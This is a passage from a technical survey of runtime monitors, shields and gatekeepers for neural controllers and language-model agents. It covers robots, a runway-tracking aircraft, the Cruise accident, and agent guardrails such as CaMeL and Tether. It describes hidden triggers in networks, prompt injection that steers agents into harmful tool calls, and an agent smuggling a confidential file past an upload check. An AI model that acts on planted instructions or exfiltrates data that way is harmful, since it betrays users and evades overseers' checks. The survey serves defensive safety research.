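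Someone may have trained the network to respond to a hidden trigger, such as a sticker that makes the robot drive to a thief's van. If every action on the way keeps the required distance from people, the monitor allows the theft. An attacker who controls the network's outputs can choose any action the specification permits. Testers are unlikely to find the trigger unless they happen to show the robot the sticker.

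Finally, the robot may cause harm that nobody specified, such as blocking a wheelchair ramp. Even the rules that engineers do write can have gaps. Schneider warns that "no message after reading a file" protects the file only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, and some of these may be deep in the system. More generally, *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) points out that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls and use only information that it observes. The robot's monitor can't protect the ramp if its sensors report only the distance to people.

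### Shields that add liveness

Some shields do more than prevent harm, and the simplest addition is to keep the goal achievable. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses specifications of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system will meet these guarantees". Its shield blocks any action after which the environment could prevent the goal forever. The network may still never pursue the goal, so the shield keeps liveness possible but doesn't guarantee it.

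One example is a pump in a mine. The pump has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The engineers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Georgescu and colleagues' system detects this, pauses the network's normal operation and weakens the assumption to fit what has happened. It then looks for a new shield, and if none exists, it weakens the guarantees as well. In tests on the pump and on *Seaquest*, the resulting agents obeyed the specification perfectly and earned near-optimal rewards. However, a repaired guarantee may be weaker than the one the engineers originally chose.

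Restricting the specification to this form keeps the computation manageable, because the time needed to compute a shield grows polynomially, whereas it grows doubly exponentially for the full temporal logic from which the form is taken.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, also enforce liveness. Their shield can be applied to networks that choose actions probabilistically. It uses a map of the system's states and possible moves. It gives unsafe actions a probability of zero, and each time the system misses a chance to make required progress, it raises the probability of making that progress at the next chance.

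For example, a robot might have to keep returning to a charging station. At one junction, its network gives a probability of 0.01 to turning towards the station and 0.99 to going straight on. After n visits without a turn, the shield adds γ·n to the probability of turning, where engineers choose γ, and rescales both probabilities so that they sum to 1. With γ = 0.1, the probability of turning is about 50% after ten such visits. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the robot is certain to turn after 188 such visits if γ = 0.1, or after 19 if γ = 1.

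A low γ leaves the network mostly free to maximize its reward but can delay the required visit for a long time. Anand and colleagues prove that, for networks trained to weight early rewards more than later ones, engineers can choose settings that make the loss of reward as small as they like, if the system can meet the requirement from every state. This result is stronger than Corsi and colleagues' bound. But the shield needs a correct map of all possible moves, and the computing time can grow exponentially with the complexity of the requirement. Anand and colleagues tested the shield on a robot in a small grid, and a crowded pavement would be much harder to map.

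Engineers can also add a timer to an ordinary Simplex design. If the network hasn't finished the job when the time runs out, a fallback that is proved to finish takes over permanently. The monitor must keep the machine in states from which the fallback can still succeed. This design requires a verified program that can do the whole job alone, which is what full distillation tries to produce. The network then only improves on that program.

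### Comparing the guarantees

Schneider's limit does not apply to a program that engineers can analyse in full. They can use a theorem prover to reason from the program's code about all its possible runs, including how the runs compare. Clarkson and Schneider show, for instance, that invariants can be used to prove hyperproperties whose violations can always be demonstrated with a fixed number of runs.

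These extra guarantees exist only if someone states and proves them. Distilled programs often come with far fewer guarantees. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree, for example, came with no proof. A distilled program could also copy a hidden trigger from the network. Engineers would find it only by inspecting the program or by trying to prove that irrelevant inputs, such as stickers, don't affect its actions.

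Neither design protects against a wrong specification. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the specification itself. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for AI agents, uses a policy of 24 rules with many exceptions, which is complicated enough for mistakes to go unnoticed. Users can describe a state that should never occur, and the tool tries to prove that no sequence of events the policy permits leads to it. This can reveal a faulty rule, but not a harm that neither the policy nor the users describe.

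The table assumes that the model is correct and that someone has carried out the proofs.

| | Guarantee | Distilled program | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Available in both** | A specified harm never happens | Provable | Provable if the core can always prevent it |
| **Lost or weakened only in the hybrid** | The task is eventually finished | Provable if the surroundings allow it | Only if the core can force progress or finish the task |
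| | The task is finished by a deadline | Provable if the surroundings allow it | Only if the fallback can still meet the deadline when it takes over |
| | Outputs reveal nothing about a secret | Provable by comparing runs | Usually only through a stricter rule |
| | Similar cases receive similar treatment | Provable by comparing runs | Only in special cases, such as when the monitor sees the runs side by side |
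| | No hidden trigger affects behaviour | Provable if someone specifies which inputs may matter | Only that a trigger can't cause a specified harm |
| | Average performance is high enough | Provable in principle, but usually only measured | Usually only measured |
| **Missing from both** | Protection against a wrong or incomplete specification | No | No |
| | Protection against a wrong model or faulty sensors | No | No |

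## What happens when the sensors, the model or the fallback is wrong?

A proof about a checked core says that the machine never enters an unsafe state if certain conditions hold. The Simplex architecture has five:

- The monitor knows the machine's current state, or at least a range that contains it.
- The machine moves as the model predicts, within the errors the model allows for.
- The machine starts inside the recoverable set.
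- The monitor finishes its check, and the fallback takes over, within the time the proof allows.
- The fallback's manoeuvre is safe in the situation the machine is really in.

### The rover on a wet road

The rover from the earlier sections has very little room for error. If its monitor lets the network accelerate at the last safe moment, the rover is moving at 10.2 m/s one control period later with 10.404 metres left, exactly the distance it needs to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s². The rover then reaches the obstacle at speed v, where

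v² = 10.2² − 2 × 3 × 10.404 = 41.6

so it crashes at about 6.5 m/s. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the proof is about a rover that brakes at 5 m/s².

The same arithmetic gives the effect of other errors, each on a dry road with everything else in order.

| Error | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The rover starts at 10 m/s only 8 metres from the obstacle, outside the recoverable set | 4.5 m/s |
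| The fallback takes over 0.1 seconds late, while the rover holds its speed | 3.2 m/s |
| The distance sensor reads half a metre too high | 2.2 m/s |

These crashes happen because the monitor waits until the last safe moment to intervene. A more permissive monitor keeps more of the network's performance but leaves less margin for errors in the model or the measurements.

### When the monitor relies on the same perception

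An accurate state estimate is often the hardest condition to meet. A machine that uses cameras usually needs a neural network to turn images into distances and positions. If the monitor uses the same network as the controller, the checked core contains an unverified part. When that network fails to detect a pedestrian, the controller keeps driving and the monitor doesn't intervene.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a system that steers an unmanned aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple controller then steers the aircraft. In a flight simulator, the system worked well in the morning and best around noon, but its success rate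 fell after 2 p.m. Its developers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m., and in the afternoon the aircraft casts a shadow on the runway. Dirt on the lens also caused failures if it covered certain parts of the image.

The monitor checks 28 rules. One of them forbids the aircraft from being right of the centreline and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds. But the monitor gets both the aircraft's position and its heading from the network. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is on the centreline, the aircraft could roll off the runway without the monitor detecting a violation. As a second source, He and Schumann added a navigation system such as GPS, but they don't treat its measurements as verified.

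Other rules check for signs that the network is unreliable. The aircraft may use the system only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., the image must not be too dark, bright or blurred, and the network's outputs must not freeze or jump. These rules can work even if the position estimate is wrong. However, they cover only the causes of error that somebody anticipated, and the time limit allows half an hour of operation after the success rate starts to fall.

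Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report "unknown" when their operating assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful answer as fact. A monitor could then switch to the fallback. This helps only if the component can detect when its assumptions fail.

### Independent sensors

Engineers can instead give the monitor its own sensors and a simple algorithm for interpreting them. FEARL's distance sensors have this role. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe an earlier design for cars called Perception Simplex, which uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A conventional algorithm groups the measured points into obstacles. Under stated conditions, it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

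y ≥ k·x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

For example, suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The algorithm is then guaranteed to detect a 0.5-metre-high obstacle within 30 metres, but a 0.3-metre one only within 10 metres. If the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, and we ignore delays, it can safely drive at up to about 17 m/s if it only has to avoid the taller obstacles, but only 10 m/s if it must also avoid the lower ones. For obstacles lower than 0.2 metres, the formula gives no guarantee at any speed.

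The main drawback of this independence is lost performance. The safety layer detects obstacles but doesn't identify them, and its only response is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues say this can slow a car down substantially even when the network makes no mistakes.

Their own design, Synergistic Simplex, tries to recover some of that performance. If the network's action fails the safety check, the safety layer sends back the violated constraints and requests another action. It overrides the network only if the second action fails too. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every action still has to pass the check.

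The second change lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection, something safety standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which this is acceptable, based on how faults spread from one component to another. They count lane detection as independent of obstacle detection if neither depends on the other's output. But two functions can meet this definition and still use the same camera, so a dirty lens could affect both. Engineers would have to rule out such shared causes of failure separately.

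### Switching too late

Even a correct check is useless if its result arrives too late. The machine keeps moving while the computer works, so a certificate that covers it now may not cover it when the computation ends. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) addresses this by tracking how long the current certificate will remain valid. Suppose a computation takes up to 0.3 seconds and the monitor samples the state every 0.1 seconds. If the certificate has more than 0.4 seconds left, it will still be valid when the computation finishes. The fallback takes over once no more than 0.1 seconds remain.

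This guarantee assumes that the fallback takes over instantly. Engineers also have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe from every state in which a certificate could be about to expire.

Many robot monitors have no such proof. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. The alarms often came too late for an intervention to work. In one set of 66 failures, 32 were unrecoverable whether the robot continued as before or tried a recovery manoeuvre. Adding the manoeuvre changed which failures were recoverable, so whether a state is recoverable depends on the fallback.

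### The Cruise accident

A fallback can also carry out its manoeuvre correctly in the wrong situation. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) to the US road safety regulator, the driverless car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. After it stopped, its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

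General Motors commissioned a technical analysis from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, which found that the Cruise robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian at first (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). She then fell out of view of its lidar object detection (Fox Business, *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that led the car to drive on: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

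The recall report doesn't describe the pull-over as formally verified, but the manoeuvre was meant to reduce risk after a collision, as a fallback should. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Engineers could have proved that the manoeuvre avoids every detected obstacle, but the proof would have wrongly assumed that nobody was under the car.

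Cruise's software could also have kept the car stationary, which would have been the right response here. Having more than one fallback therefore doesn't remove the dependence on perception, because the system has to recognise which one the situation requires.

Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the 950 affected cars had each driven 100 miles a day, that rate would have meant one such collision every three and a half months to three years. The company updated the collision-detection software and said that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the October accident.

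*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a fixed order of fallbacks for when no permitted action is left. The robot first brakes, then tries reversing to an earlier state, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over. This relies on braking being acceptable in every state within the robot's operating limits. After the Cruise collision, braking and then asking a person would have been safe, but reversing could have injured the woman further.

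### Larger margins

Engineers can make the guarantee less fragile by proving it for worse conditions than they expect. If the rover's model allows for braking as weak as 3 m/s², the rover needs 17.34 metres to stop from 10.2 m/s. The monitor then lets a rover travelling at 10 m/s accelerate only if the gap is at least 18.35 metres, instead of 11.41. On a dry road, this leaves the network about 7 metres less usable space. On ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², the rover would still hit the obstacle at 8.3 m/s.

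Engineers can have less to get right if they need to model only part of the system's behaviour accurately. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) requires an accurate model of the recovery manoeuvre, but not of the driving of the high-performance controller, which runs unmodified until a certified switching time. The proof covers disturbances and model errors up to a stated limit, so it applies only if those the machine meets in operation stay within that limit.

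Engineers can also let data determine the margin. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), the controller uses the smallest margin for which the evidence so far shows an acceptably low risk, and the largest available one if no margin qualifies. This can be much less cautious than using a worst-case margin, but the guarantee then only limits the probability of a violation.

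### Checking certificates at run time

A monitor can also check the assumptions while the machine runs, as ModelPlex does when it compares measured motion with the model. But on the rover's wet road, the monitor may not detect how weak the brakes are until the rover brakes hard, and by then the rover may be too close to stop.

Another reason learned barrier certificates need such checks is that engineers often can't verify them completely in advance. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses a monitor to verify only the part of the certificate that covers states the machine could soon reach. A grid over six variables can need a trillion points, but following a single path takes only about 100. The exact path isn't known in advance, so the monitor computes a region that contains every state the machine could reach within a chosen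 time, then checks the certificate's conditions in the relevant part of that region.

If the fallback needs h seconds of warning and the monitor observes the machine every ε seconds, each check must look h + 2ε seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested run-time checks on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite, with six state variables and a control interval of 100 milliseconds. They also tried to verify one certificate in advance, a network with eight layers of 16 units, but this had not finished after two hours. The run-time checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. The checks found violations of this certificate's conditions in 5 of 323 runs with a look-ahead of 4 seconds and in 164 with a look-ahead of 20 seconds, so a faulty certificate can be good enough for many short flights.

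The resulting guarantee covers only the next few seconds of one run, and it still depends on the model that predicts where the satellite can go. Henzinger and colleagues warn that if the satellite is already close to leaving the certified region, the fallback may not react in time.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) do not use a model in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. High values of their certificate B mean danger, the opposite of the function h in earlier sections. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most B's starting value, so a machine that starts at B = 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of becoming unsafe.

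The monitor tests whether B really doesn't rise on average. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that B will rise. The gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ·(change in B)

where λ is the size of the bet. If the certificate is valid, these bets have no expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The monitor therefore raises an alarm at 20 units.

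The betting rule affects how soon the alarm comes. Under the simplest rule, the gambler's money equals B divided by B's starting value, and the alarm comes when B reaches 20 times that value. If B starts at 0.02, the alarm comes at 0.4, but if B starts at 0.1, it comes at 2, when the machine could already be unsafe. Cao and colleagues' rule stops betting when B has recently been falling, which preserves earlier winnings. In a test on one system with an invalid certificate, their rule raised more alarms than a valid certificate would permit for 78% of starting states, compared with 24% for the simplest rule.

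The researchers also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. An alarm from the monitor stopped the arm and locked its joints. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without this stop and in 19 with it. Completed tasks fell only from 12 to 10, but the faults prevented most tasks from being completed even without the stop.

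In some of the 19 remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough data to raise an alarm. Cao and colleagues had already chosen a setting that makes alarms come earlier, which raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run, although no run without a fault triggered one. With the ordinary 10% limit, 40 of the faulty runs were unsafe. They prove a limit on false alarms, but not on how many dangerous runs the monitor misses.

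### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose engineers make 99 test stops with the rover and record how far each one overshoots the model's prediction. They add the 95th smallest overshoot to the safety margin. The next stop then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the margin. They don't need to know why the model is wrong, and the method works for a neural network of any size.

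It does require the test stops and the new stop to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Ninety-nine stops on a dry road provide no guarantee for a stop on a wet road. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls exchangeability a strong assumption for measurements taken one after another, as in a control system.

The same method can bound perception errors. The University of Florida researchers who developed one version recommend letting the bound vary with the machine's state and time. For the runway aircraft, a single bound could be needlessly wide in the morning and too narrow in the afternoon.

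A bound on one prediction is also much weaker than a bound on a whole journey. If a bound holds with 99.9% probability at each of the 12,000 steps of a 20-minute delivery, it fails 12 times per delivery on average. Not every failure leads to a collision, but 99.9% can't be read as the chance of a safe delivery.

In the cruise control experiments in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a filter with a fixed conformal margin kept the car safe in 144 of 180 test runs. An adaptive margin, which changes as new errors come in, raised this to 161. The paper gives no guarantee for the complete system. Adaptive margins widen only after larger errors have occurred, so they take time to respond.

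Statistical bounds can also keep the fallback from taking over too soon. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (June 2026) studies a learned spacecraft controller. A shield that switches to a safe holding mode and stays there can prevent even a capable controller from recovering by itself. The paper instead proposes a certificate that uses conformal prediction to set a deadline for recovery. With this certificate, the learned controller stayed in charge 94.5% of the time, and the shield still caught cases in which the spacecraft failed to recover.

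Such a deadline is useful only if the spacecraft can survive until then. If engineers calibrate the deadline on successful recoveries, it limits how often the shield interrupts a controller that would have recovered. But they need separate evidence that the fallback can still rescue the spacecraft after the deadline.

### Which conditions a distilled program shares

Full distillation removes the handover between controllers, so the system no longer needs a separate fallback that is safe whenever it takes over. The distilled program still has to finish its calculations on time, but this is easier to ensure for a short program than for a large network.

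A proof that the distilled program never hits an obstacle still holds only if the state estimate is correct, the starting state is permitted and the model covers the real motion. If the proof assumes braking at 5 m/s², a wet road invalidates it too. The program must also behave safely in situations like the one after the Cruise collision, and a proof covers those only if engineers have included them in the model.

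In some respects, the distilled program needs more than the hybrid does. Its proof has to cover everything it does to complete the task, while the hybrid's proof mainly needs a model of the fallback and of the short time before the fallback takes over. The program also depends on more measurements than a monitor does, so engineers are less likely to be able to get them all from simple, independent sensors.

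## Does the design carry over to language-model agents and more capable AI?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools. If a user asks it to pay this month's invoices, the model chooses tool calls, such as opening a mailbox, reading an invoice and telling a bank to pay £240. The model is far too large to verify, but each tool call is a short, structured message that a small program can check before the call runs. Engineers can therefore treat the model as the advanced controller and put a shield between it and its tools.

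Agents need this protection partly because they read text written by strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an instruction planted in an email or web page can steer an agent into a harmful series of tool calls that each look ordinary.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers the Simplex architecture relevant to agents but calls the transfer "non-trivial" because agents fail through flawed reasoning rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors. But the cause of a failure doesn't matter if a shield checks every action. A more serious difficulty is deciding which actions are safe when they affect private files, contracts and people's beliefs rather than speeds and distances.

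### How a checker tests a tool call

*ActGov* (2026) gives a compact description of the check. At step i the model proposes a tool call. The checker reduces the call and the relevant history to a short set of records rᵢ, such as the amount, the recipient and the total paid so far. It then compares these records with a written policy P:

V(rᵢ, P) = allow or deny

The tool runs only if V returns "allow". V is deterministic, so the same records always produce the same result. It doesn't take the conversation as input, so a persuasive message can't change the result unless it changes the records.

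Suppose a company lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to £1,000 a day, and s is the total authorised so far today. The checker allows a payment of a pounds only if the recipient is on the approved list, a is positive, and

s + a ≤ 1,000

It then adds a to s. The total starts the day at zero and no permitted payment can take it above 1,000, so by induction the limit holds whatever the model proposes.

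Small changes to this rule would make it fail. If the checker tested each payment separately, the agent could make twenty payments of £900. If two proposals of £600 arrived together and the checker tested both before updating s, both would pass. The proofs in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) assume that calls arrive one at a time. Its checker counts each call against its limit before the tool runs and doesn't restore the allowance if the tool fails. This can waste some of the allowance, but a payment that went through despite an error message still counts.

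### Why a misleading email is harder

Suppose the same agent answers customers' emails, and the company wants a rule that it must never mislead anyone. The checker can confirm that the recipient is a customer, that the agent has sent only one reply and that no private file is attached, but these checks don't establish whether the text is misleading.

If the agent writes that an order left the warehouse this morning, a program could in principle compare the claim with the shipping records. But a true statement can also mislead. "We have had no complaints about this model" gives the wrong impression if the model went on sale yesterday. To detect this, the checker would need to predict what the customer will conclude, which takes about as much understanding as writing the email.

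The company could restrict the agent to fixed templates, with the order number and delivery date filled in from the database. The rule would then be easy to check, but the agent could not answer unusual questions. A second language model could judge the text instead, but *Tether* notes that such judges offer no formal guarantee and are also vulnerable to prompt injection. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into verified checks on tool calls, does not cover rules about what an agent may say.

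### What replaces the fallback

A drone's fallback controller has to keep the drone flying, but a software agent can usually wait, so the simplest fallback is for the checker to refuse the tool call and leave files and accounts as they were. Refusal can still do harm. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the checker then blocks the purchase of a new one, the customer has no flight.

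A second option is to ask a person. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user has a son called Bob, but might also have a new colleague with that name. A rule in the paper's policy language, also called AgentSpec, has a trigger (a transfer), a condition (the recipient is not a verified family member) and a response (ask the user). The response can also be to stop, to carry out a prepared action, or to have the model reconsider, though reconsidering relies on the unverified model again.

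Approval has to apply to a specific action. In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, a person approves one exact call, and the approval expires once the agent uses it. If the agent edits the document after approval, it has to ask again. The checker confirms that an approval exists, but it can't check whether the person made a good decision.

The third option is to undo the action. *Tether* runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records what the command does to files and the network. If everything complies with the policy, *Tether* makes the changes permanent; otherwise, it discards them. It holds each outgoing network request until the check is complete, because nobody can take back a request once it has reached another company's server.

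This lets the checker judge a command by its effects. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless status report to an outside website but not a confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but *Tether* allows the first and blocks the second, because copying gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label.

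The choice of response greatly affects how useful the agent remains. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared five responses on the Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures are averages over four kinds of attack.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
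| Block the action and continue | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Explaining a violation without blocking the action doesn't really shield anything, because the model can ignore the explanation. Doing both keeps the protection and lets the model look for another way to finish the task. With this response, the agent completed about as many tasks under attack as an unprotected agent did without an attack (61.7%). Many of the robot shields in earlier sections had no step for finding another way, which may be why some robots got stuck.

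### Separating the plan from untrusted text

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, limits what an attacker's text can influence in the first place. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. One language model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second language model, which has no access to tools, reads emails and documents and extracts items such as an address.
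3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

A planted instruction can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change a value the plan uses. Suppose the plan is to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker could post a false address there. The address is labeled as coming from an untrusted source, so a rule that recipients must come from trusted sources blocks the message. The rule also blocks the message if the address is correct, so the user would have to supply it some other way.

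CaMeL applies its policies only when the plan reaches a tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a finite model and uses a model checker to examine every path through it. One of their policies is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without the security team's approval. If a plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects this only after the agent has done most of the work, while CaMeLoT rejects the plan before it runs and gives the language model a counterexample to help it repair the plan. The same approach would catch the flight problem if someone wrote a rule that every cancelled booking must have a replacement.

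CaMeLoT can also check some liveness properties, for example that the agent eventually closes every incident ticket it opens. It can do this because it has the whole plan in advance, whereas a monitor that checks one step at a time can't guarantee such properties. In effect, the language model writes a small program for each task and the checker verifies it, which brings the design closer to full distillation. The proof covers only the plan, so a ticket could still stay open if the ticketing service failed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some features of Python make such analysis difficult and recommends a simpler language for plans.

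### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Measuring the share of performance kept requires a verified program that does the same job without the network. No such program can follow open-ended instructions in plain English, so the useful comparison for agents is between an agent with its shield and the same agent without it.

In a test with simulated household robots, AgentSpec blocked every hazardous instruction, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without it, the robot carried out up to 79% of such instructions, depending on the category. The robot's success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3% with AgentSpec. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result is weak evidence that AgentSpec would stop hazards nobody has described. When a language model wrote the rules from a few examples, the rules caught about 71% of the robot's hazards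 and, in a separate test of coding agents, 87% of risky programs.

VeriGuard, a system developed by Miculicich and colleagues, reduced the success rate of attacks from between 50% and 64% to zero across the four language models they tested. Its effect on task completion depended on the model. Under attack, GPT-4.1's completion rate rose from 43% to 57% with VeriGuard, because the attacks had been disrupting its work. Claude Sonnet 4 was better at finishing tasks despite an attack, and its completion rate fell from 89% to 85%.

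A shield can help even when nobody is attacking. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks on tool calls can raise an agent's success rate, because they block database changes that would make the task impossible to finish.

Other policies reduce task completion much more. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo, a standard test of resistance to prompt injection. An agent with only AgentDojo's own defence, which limits the agent to tools that seem relevant to the request, completed 83.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it. Adding a policy that tracks where data came from reduced this to 62.5%, and adding a stricter policy on information flow reduced it to 33.2%. Both policies kept successful attacks below 1%. The same software enforced both, so the difference in task completion comes from the rules. How much the rules permit therefore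 matters as much for agents as for robots.

*Tether* has some of the best results on realistic work. On two sets of coding tasks, it blocked every attack that its tracing could follow and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. It used the same policy for every task, changing only the list of sensitive files. The perfect score excludes attacks that involve systems *Tether* can't trace in detail, such as databases, although it can detect and block access to them. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges, which *Tether* says no formal guardrail could stop without making the agent less useful.

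### What engineers have proved about these systems

Many agent shields are ordinary programs without proofs. The systems described above differ in how much they prove.

| System | What is proved | What engineers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Nothing | The rules and the code that applies them |
| CaMeL | Nothing | The interpreter, the labels and the policy functions |
| CaMeLoT | A model of each plan satisfies the chosen policies | The translation of the plan into the model, and the labels |
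| VeriGuard | The policy code meets its formal contract | The contract, and the language model that supplies the code's inputs |
| Agenra | The core's main functions have the stated properties | The surrounding Python code, the labels and the tools |
| Tether | The policy engine works as defined, and the policy meets chosen requirements | The sandbox, and the program that infers what each command did |

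VeriGuard's proof covers a policy function but not the inputs that function receives. A language model writes both the function and a contract for it from a request in plain English, and a verifier proves that the function meets the contract. When the agent is running, another call to a language model extracts the function's inputs from the agent's output. If it extracts £1,000 instead of £10,000, the verified function applies its policy to the wrong amount. A robot monitor that relies on an unverified perception network has the same weakness.

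VeriGuard's test results don't show that the proof prevented any attacks either. Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, and successful attacks had already fallen to zero before they added formal verification. A language model that judged each action also stopped every attack, though the agents' task completion rate was then 12 to 23 percentage points lower. The proof may still help against mistakes that the benchmark doesn't contain.

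Shivakumar and colleagues show why proofs about policies are useful even when the rules look simple. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the checker uses the first permission that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission. It can then no longer delete B, although the original policy allowed that, and it can delete A a second time, which was forbidden. In a test with 51 policy changes, their tool certified all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that didn't.

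### The gatekeeper proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar arrangement for much more capable AI, including systems more intelligent than people. It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether an output satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure that others can check.

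The AI can't act on the world directly, because the verifier has to approve its outputs first. A system that checks an AI's outputs in this way is often called a gatekeeper.

For example, an AI might propose how much electricity each power station should produce over the next hour. The plan sends 80 megawatts along a line that can carry 100. The gatekeeper can approve the plan if the world model shows that changes in demand could add at most 15 megawatts, but has to reject it if they could add 25. The gatekeeper therefore approves fewer plans when the model's predictions are more uncertain.

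Checking a payment limit requires only a few records, while Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. They don't require a complete model of the world, and the detail needed depends on the application.

They also compare their proposal with the approach that Tegmark and Omohundro favour, which is to extract a readable program from the AI and verify that program. The rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well, and a model of the world may similarly be easier to write down than a skilled policy for acting in it. This is the general argument for a checked core, applied to advanced AI. It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond chess, where people know the rules exactly because they invented them.

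### How ARIA's programme changed

The best-funded attempt to put the proposal into practice is a programme, initially led by Dalrymple, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years. The programme aimed to use advanced AI to build gatekeepers for particular applications, such as balancing electricity grids and planning clinical trials.

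One part of the programme would have given a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose version. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists this part as cancelled. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than expected. Ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities the funding was meant to produce, so it made more sense to build better verification tools for them to use.

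Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds a political reason. The original programme hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, but Ammann writes that timely international consensus on this had become "less likely". The programme moved the £18 million to its verification tools and made cybersecurity its first application. ARIA now funds teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs, and another team tries to break it.

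The programme still includes the Simplex design. Ammann describes a possible application to physical infrastructure in which a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller are certified as one system.

Neither reason for the change is evidence that gatekeepers can't work. But the programme has dropped the work on a general-purpose gatekeeper that would have tested the idea most directly.

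### Can a small checker control a system it doesn't understand?

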